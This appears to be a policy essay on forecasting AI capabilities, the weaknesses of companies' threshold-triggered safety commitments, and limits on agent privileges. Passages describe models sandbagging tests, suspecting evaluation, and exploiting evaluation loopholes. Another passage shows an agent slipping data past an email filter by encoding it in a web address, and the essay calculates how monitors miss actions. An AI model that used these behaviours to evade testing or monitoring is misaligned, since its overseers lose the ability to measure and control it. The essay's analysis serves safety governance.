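Later forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI and many expecting very rapid progress. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted scores on three of the same benchmarks by extending past trends. Where the table gives two figures for the trend forecast, the lower one assumes weak elicitation and the higher one strong elicitation.

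| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Survey median for end of 2025 | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 55% or 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% |
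| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | None | 40.7% |

Some of the starting scores were soon out of date. After OpenAI announced o3, the best scores rose to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers updated the survey several weeks after it opened. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

The survey median was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 20 points too low on Cybench. The Cybench error matters because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a danger threshold for cyberattacks. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. The trend forecast was also too low on Cybench, and it put parity with human experts on RE-Bench at around December 2026, about a year too late.

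The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise in cybersecurity and 65% in model autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that happened too. Changes in these ratings are harder to interpret than benchmark scores, because a company can raise a rating as a precaution. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices.

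A published forecast can also mislead because of a simple mistake. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* included a graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The group's later report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that actual progress ran at 1.04 times the central pace in its April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph, which contained an error. Anyone who planned from the graph would have expected progress too soon, even though the underlying model was about right.

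Some forecasts for 2026 and beyond can already be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem* (Freiberger, 2026). This suggests that the panel expected slower progress in maths than has occurred, although one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

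Progress has been less even outside maths. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's midyear check on a set of predictions, found that AI had easily met the low-end prediction for maths, solving the hardest problem at that year's olympiad. AI had not met a high-end prediction about writing a long, excellent text game from a one-paragraph request.

Low scores on a test can give little warning that later models will score much higher. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, Mowshowitz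 reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Nobody could have drawn a useful trend line through scores that were all close to zero. The models' skill may have jumped during those eight months, or it may have grown for years below the level the test could detect, as in the ten-step task. A developer can partly guard against missing such growth by scoring the separate steps of a dangerous task as well as the whole.

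### Do tests capture what a model can do now?

Once a model exists, testers can measure it directly, but the result depends on how they set up the test. Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. A tester who had only the standard result would have concluded that nearly a third of the test was beyond the model. Similarly, the two trend forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 points because only one assumes strong elicitation.

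OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may find better ways to use the model after release. This can make it more dangerous even if its weights don't change.

Tests can also overstate ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can earn them a high score without the skill being tested. Leaked answers can also inflate scores, so OpenAI built a new set of software flaws for Astra.

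*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends a slower kind of test to deal with both errors. Evaluators give the agent a long, realistic job, read the record of its actions, and step in if it gets stuck on something unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a person could get the agent past a website that blocks all automated visitors. These tests can give early warning of new abilities, but they use small samples and depend heavily on the evaluators' judgement, so it would be hard to base a numerical threshold on them.

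Scores are also hard to compare over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public records for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a result on METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. METR had also revised the test. Across seven models tested on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two series would see progress speed up partly because the test had changed. The audit is small and its single author chose the systems, so it deserves less weight than the larger studies, but it does show that some confident trend lines rest on very few public observations.

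All of these errors could occur even when a model is performing as well as it can. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it won't reveal an ability that the model withholds every time. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as failure on easy questions alongside success on hard ones, or train the model further on the task to see whether the ability suddenly appears.

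Because a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, failing a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than passing one. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, it has shown that it can do so, unless it already knew the answer. If it fails, it may lack the ability, have had poor tools, or be sandbagging.

A model can behave differently in a test only if it suspects that it is being tested, and recent models suspect this very often. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases and gave no sign of considering this in the other 4%. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, so the figure applies most directly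 to tests of behavior.

The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or that the model can tell a test from real use. To settle the second question, the institute would also need to measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate were also 96%, the model's behaviour in tests might be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's own tests also found more voiced suspicion in the model than in the company's other recent models. The company says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

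Evaluation awareness matters for capability tests if the model has some reason to hide what it can do. A developer that can't rule out that possibility has to rely more on further training and on evidence from actual use. Otherwise its results neither establish a danger nor exclude one, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity".

### Do test scores predict real harm?

Even an accurate test may measure the wrong thing. The clearest evidence comes from biology, which has both a difficult written test and a laboratory trial from about the same time.

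*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities from the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists when both answered the same questions. Based on these scores, one might expect a novice with such a model to do well in a laboratory.

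*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that expectation with 153 novices. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial and randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025. Some models had their biological safeguards removed, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Everyone had the necessary materials, minimal instructions and eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

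In a trial of 153 people, access to models made no significant difference to how many completed all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 5.2% of the group with models completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the group without. Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

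So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Even if ten of the 77 people with models had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't let most novices do this work, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much any model helps people who already have laboratory training. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials, which makes the task harder than in the trial, but could spend more than eight weeks on it.

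Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would succeed, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The differences between the groups are noisy, but every group's forecast was too high. In the earlier survey, experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. Both errors make sense if people underestimate how fast AI gains written knowledge and overestimate how much that knowledge helps a beginner in the lab.

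After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They thought a future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI would raise the estimate to 0.7%. They evidently regard such a trial as informative, but far from a direct measure of the danger.

In cybersecurity, a test can resemble a real attack much more closely. An evaluator can let a model attack a realistic copy of a company's systems, as the UK institute did with the simulated network that Astra took over. The evaluator can then see whether the model carries out the attack, instead of guessing from written answers. Real networks also have defenders who respond, though, and real attackers need a motive and a target.

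The evidence on a third case, AI research, differs between companies. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration.

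If METR is right, progress is now twice as fast as a forecaster who extended the 2024–25 trend would expect. The estimate also puts Anthropic close to its own threshold of a doubling caused by automation. But "most" of a doubling falls short of that threshold, and progress on well-specified tasks may not match progress in research as a whole. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers.

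Google DeepMind reported a much steadier trend, with its internal index of capability rising at a constant rate and no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. So a model can be very good at writing code without making the whole research process much faster.

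Google DeepMind's position may already be changing. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's head, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A steady index up to October is still evidence that capability doesn't always grow in jumps, at least when averaged over many tests. But thresholds concern particular skills, and an average can hide a sudden rise in one dangerous skill.

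### False alarms and misses

A false alarm leads a developer to add safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist, while a miss leaves a real danger without them. The forecasts that put the virology result too late and the Cybench result too low were both misses. A government that had planned its biological safeguards around the virology forecast would have been about five years late. If METR is right about Anthropic's August report, that was an error in the same direction. The forecasts for the laboratory trial erred towards a false alarm.

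Loopholes in tests and leaked answers cause false alarms by making a model look more capable than it is. Weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and tests too small to catch a rare behaviour cause misses. It is still unclear whether companies raised a false alarm over biological weapons in 2025, because the trial covered only novices and could have missed a moderate benefit.

A developer can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the score at which a test flags a model as dangerous, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. On average, it will miss one dangerous model and raise 18 false alarms. If the developer lowers the score so that the test flags 99% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones, it will miss an average of 0.1 dangerous models but raise 45 false alarms.

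The lower alarm prevents 0.9 misses but causes 27 extra false alarms, or 30 for each miss prevented. It is worth having if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy to believe for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but much less likely for an office agent that might overpay an invoice.

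## Why do threshold-triggered commitments fail?

A threshold-triggered commitment can fail even if the developer tests its models carefully. The results may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer may have strong reasons to read them favourably. The developer may be unable to build the safeguards it promised, or may find that it would fall behind its rivals while building them. A model may gain abilities after the test. Some companies have worded their policies so loosely that outsiders cannot tell whether a decision complies with them.

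Many of the documented cases come from Anthropic. It was the first company to publish such a policy and has explained its changes more fully than most, so the number of cases isn't evidence that it is worse at keeping its promises than other companies.

### Tests that leave the question open

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

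Slower studies have not settled the matter. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If ability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a nine-month study finishes when the newest models are almost five times as able as the one it tested. A positive result would still be useful, because newer models can probably do at least as much, but a negative result would reveal little about the models then in use.

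Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other developers to act too by showing them its evidence when a model reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and later led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, now thinks this was a mistake. The plan assumed that models would cross a single line early enough for safeguards to be ready in time, but late enough for the danger to convince people. He wrote that nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

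It has been just as hard to tell whether models have crossed the threshold for AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A day later, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic had passed the threshold in its current policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's position that week was that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

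Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. The day before, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company had published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the declaration was based on expected progress rather than on this one model. But if the July models had met the threshold, the declaration came almost four months late.

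A developer can deal with much of this ambiguity by applying safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. Precaution does less to persuade rivals, because a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case for asking them to restrict theirs. It also becomes harder as the safeguards become more expensive.

### The incentive not to declare

Karnofsky has described first-hand what happens when the required safeguards are very demanding. Under Anthropic's old policy, people at the company generally understood the next thresholds for weapons and AI research to require protection against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could build the protection in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect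 would be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he expected little public benefit in return. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, and that this pressure distorted the company's work on risk. But he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

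This testimony comes from one insider who was arguing for a policy change. It is still fairly good evidence, because employees rarely volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under commercial pressure.

Even if no one is dishonest, a company can face pressure not to declare that a model has passed a threshold. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has passed one. If it has, releasing it without the extra safeguards will do 100 units of harm, 10 of which fall on the company. If the company declares the threshold passed, it must add the safeguards and loses 5 units. If it stays silent, it loses 3 units on average, so it does better by staying silent, even though the expected total harm is 30 units. If it lost only 2 units by adding the safeguards, it would do better by declaring.

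Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It activated ASL-3 safeguards without being certain they were required, and it reports that the burden on its operations was reasonable. It declared the AI research threshold crossed only after its policy had dropped the general duty to pause at that threshold. Two cases can't establish the pattern, though, and Anthropic may have made the second declaration because the acceleration had become too obvious to deny by November.

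Outside review is the most direct remedy, because the reviewers do not bear the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been crossed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a limited version. The three METR researchers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR also had extensive non-public data, and this time it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

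That disagreement is the best evidence so far that reviewers can catch a late declaration. But it became public almost three months after the risk report, and readers cannot verify much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Safeguards that a company cannot deliver

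Anthropic's first policy described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left those for ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The company expected to define them once it understood more capable models better. It later found that no single company could meet some of the likely requirements. RAND, an American research organisation, defines a security level, SL5, for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. RAND calls this level "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. A company that promises to reach such a level before it develops more capable models has in effect promised to stop developing them.

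Developers can also revise a commitment shortly before it takes effect. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many outside users bypassing the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a standard just before it applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or backing out of a commitment.

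xAI, the developer of the Grok models, offers a less well explained case. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework followed in August without them.

Anthropic made the largest revision to its policy on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. It gave three reasons: ambiguous tests weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. The table compares the new version with the previous one.

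| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | Only in certain competitive situations |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry, not promised |
| First AI research threshold | A model that can do an entry-level remote researcher's job | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
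| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later levels | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its anonymous channel for reporting violations and a roughly annual outside check on procedure. By July it had issued four more versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes.

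Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). A company that broke such a promise would face much more scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that released a model after publishing a report admitting high risk. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting, and that people who had understood the pause as binding will trust the new promises less.

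Some criticisms of Anthropic's new policy concern steps the company could easily have taken, such as promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy also left out radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, without explanation. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

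Even so, Williams and Freund became more favourable to the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that it had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an exception in the old policy, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and add new forms of accountability. They prefer the third option, and especially value the reports on internal models, because a model can be dangerous before release.

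Their argument is persuasive if one accepts that Anthropic would not have paused. It is a weaker defence of the rest of the new policy, since Anthropic could have dropped the general pause and still adopted the firmer promises they suggest.

Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can make safety work worse. A promise about an unfamiliar future helps only if the people who made it guessed correctly what would matter. His example is ASL-3 security, where the company put much effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew attention away from many smaller repairs that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

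In his view, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. A result from Anthropic supports this. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company, which had expressed only moderate confidence, finished on 6 October, almost three months early. This shows that a non-binding goal can lead to difficult work getting done. But Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, and the result doesn't show what happens when such a goal conflicts with a product launch.

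Critics reply that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky accepts that this is partly fair. The new policy's text doesn't require a company to write a good Risk Report or a demanding Roadmap, so he relies on committed staff and on outsiders who compare different companies' documents. At a company with neither, critics could at least have pointed to a specific commitment under the old kind of policy.

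### Rivals who do not stop

In the policy itself, Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for relaxing its promise. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it acted in anticipation of the problem.

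Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 instead starts with weaker promises, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals match the stronger ones or if it has a clear lead.

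Other companies have similar clauses. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so Meta's safeguards could fail to trigger if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers a standard of this kind, it also lowers the baseline for the others. Each company can then correctly argue that it adds little to the danger, even as the total danger keeps growing.

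OpenAI's conditions limit this slide but may not stop it. Suppose its filters block 95% of attacks and a rival releases a comparable model whose filters block 80%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. It would also have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, which is easier to argue once the rival's model is available to everyone.

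The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so one company's pause would not lead the others to pause. If he is right, no company can solve the problem by rewording its own policy, and the remedy has to be a rule that binds all of them.

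Williams and Freund drew this conclusion and complained that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning required. The company has since moved in that direction. In September, its chief executive called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessment, auditing, and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators without waiting for a law.

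Competition can also raise standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He has a stake in this claim, but the spread of the frameworks is documented. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost. But companies can just as easily copy a rival that weakens its commitments, which worries Williams and Freund.

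### Abilities that come from outside the model

A threshold usually applies to a model, which the developer usually tests before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that the model's capability before release is increasingly the wrong thing to measure. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which uses such thresholds. They describe three ways to make a system more capable without improving the underlying model.

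**Inference gain** comes from using more computing power while the model answers, either to think for longer or to make many attempts and keep the best. In 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 model beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

**Systems gain** comes from what people add to a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, extra training for a narrow purpose, or a scaffold (software that organises the model's work). Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool for a spying campaign.

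**Asset gain** comes from things the testers lacked, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware. Its size is very hard to estimate because people who have these assets keep them secret. Research that Goemans and colleagues cite found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

A simple case of inference gain shows what this does to a one-off test. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

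1 − 0.98^k

A tester who makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who makes 200 attempts with the same weights has a 98% chance. The attacker does need a way to recognise the success, which is easy for a computer break-in and much harder for a biological design.

A finding that a model is below a threshold holds only for the budget, tools and data that the testers used. Scaffolds make this problem worse because they cost little compared with training and spread freely once people know how to build them. Inference gain also weakens the safeguards on the most capable models. If a smaller model with freely downloadable weights can do the same job with more computing power, an attacker does not need to get past a company's filters.

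Goemans and colleagues still support testing models, but suggest that developers ask what an attacker with given resources could achieve in a given time, instead of looking for a model's absolute limit. They also suggest that developers keep testing after release and watch public benchmarks for new techniques. Forecasts look most promising for inference gain, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, and least promising for asset gain.

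Beyond the model, the paper recommends overseeing the companies that build systems on top of models, the organisations as a whole, agents' access and interactions, and perhaps cloud computing. It says monitoring the cloud faces large legal, technical and commercial obstacles.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding can achieve, since most of the impressive scaffolds used a model at or near the frontier. The paper argues that these gains increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the most anyone can do still depends on the best model. This seems right for misuse, where the number of capable attackers matters a great deal. However, this is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how much each kind of gain contributed to recent progress.

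### Policies that commit companies to little

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much the companies' policies promise. They drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. Two researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

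The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

Some of the gaps affect thresholds directly. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they would repeat their tests, which matters more if a model's abilities can grow after release. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short.

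The 18% is a score for written promises, not an estimate of how often companies keep them. A company with good private practices would score badly if its policy was short, and a company that promised a lot would score well even if it did little. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. The standard is deliberately demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their methods.

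Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so the company's 34% includes credit for the pause commitment it later dropped.

A framework that combined the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where companies could adopt the risk committees and internal audits that banks use. Methods for analysing AI risk are less developed, and even the combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis.

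Loose wording may suit a company that is still learning what works, but it suits a regulator much less. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, yet a violation is hard to prove when the framework says only that the developer "may" act. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments, including one on outside testing of its safeguards.

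## How do limits on an agent's privileges protect, whatever the model can do?

An agent can cause harm through its actions only if it has both the ability to carry them out and access to whatever it would act on. A model capable of emptying a bank account can't do so if none of its requests reach the bank. Limits on privileges restrict access, which the owner of a system can set directly, without the measurements or forecasts of ability that threshold-triggered commitments depend on.

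### The argument from access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for limiting AI systems' power in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and describe loss of control in two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who fear superintelligent AI often doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by training powerful systems not to act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the first step with measures such as least privilege and access controls from computer security, and automatic cut-offs from safety engineering.

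A capable model might gain access by persuading someone to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But limits on privileges are supposed to protect whatever the model can do, so they should not depend on a forecast of its abilities. A company can reduce that dependence by letting only a few people expand an agent's privileges and giving the agent no way to contact them.

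Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), applies similar reasoning to human attackers. A biological attack requires materials and specialised equipment as well as knowledge, so screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not the attacker learned the method from an AI. Screening limits people's access, and a company's limits on its own agent can't replace it, because a criminal who runs a private copy of a model won't apply those limits.

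Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory reaches a similar conclusion from the way institutions trust people in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026). A scientist knows that hiding a fault to make a simulation look successful would risk their career, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Its owners therefore have to restrain it from outside, and should do so more tightly the more it can change and the harder those changes are to undo.

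McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that judging an agent's behaviour can't replace controlling its access. In one example, a filter screens an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data. But the agent also has a web browser, so it can send the data out unfiltered by putting it into a web address and opening the page.

McCann supports this with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its actions will comply with a given policy. McCann proposes letting programs compute anything but giving them no direct means of acting. A program can only submit a structured request, such as "pay supplier 14 £150", and a single checkpoint decides whether to carry it out. Comparing that request with a list of rights is easy, however complicated the program is.

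The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that catches every violation, as long as the checker may also reject some harmless programs. McCann's calculation about monitoring matters more in practice. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance would be higher for a capable agent looking for the gap, because it would not choose its actions at random.

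### From a request to an action

The process below largely follows Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in such controls. The example is again the office agent that pays invoices.

1. Before the agent starts, a person specifies what this kind of task needs, such as reading new invoices and paying approved suppliers. The enforcement layer grants those rights only if the person who started the task also has them.
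2. The model proposes a complete action, such as a payment of £150 to supplier 14 for a particular invoice.
3. The enforcement layer freezes the request and looks for a permission token that covers both the action and its target. A token for reading supplier 14's record doesn't cover paying supplier 14.
4. If there is no such token, the layer refuses. If there is one, the layer compares the amount and the running totals with the agent's limits.
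5. The layer adds the bank credentials and sends exactly the request it checked. The model sees the result but never the credentials.
6. The layer records the request and the outcome in a log that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

Freezing the request prevents anyone from changing the payee between the check and the payment.

The fourth step is an example of default refusal, which means rejecting everything that nobody has expressly granted. If someone adds a new tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. If actions were allowed by default, the company would have to list every harmful one in advance, and a more capable model could find one missing from the list.

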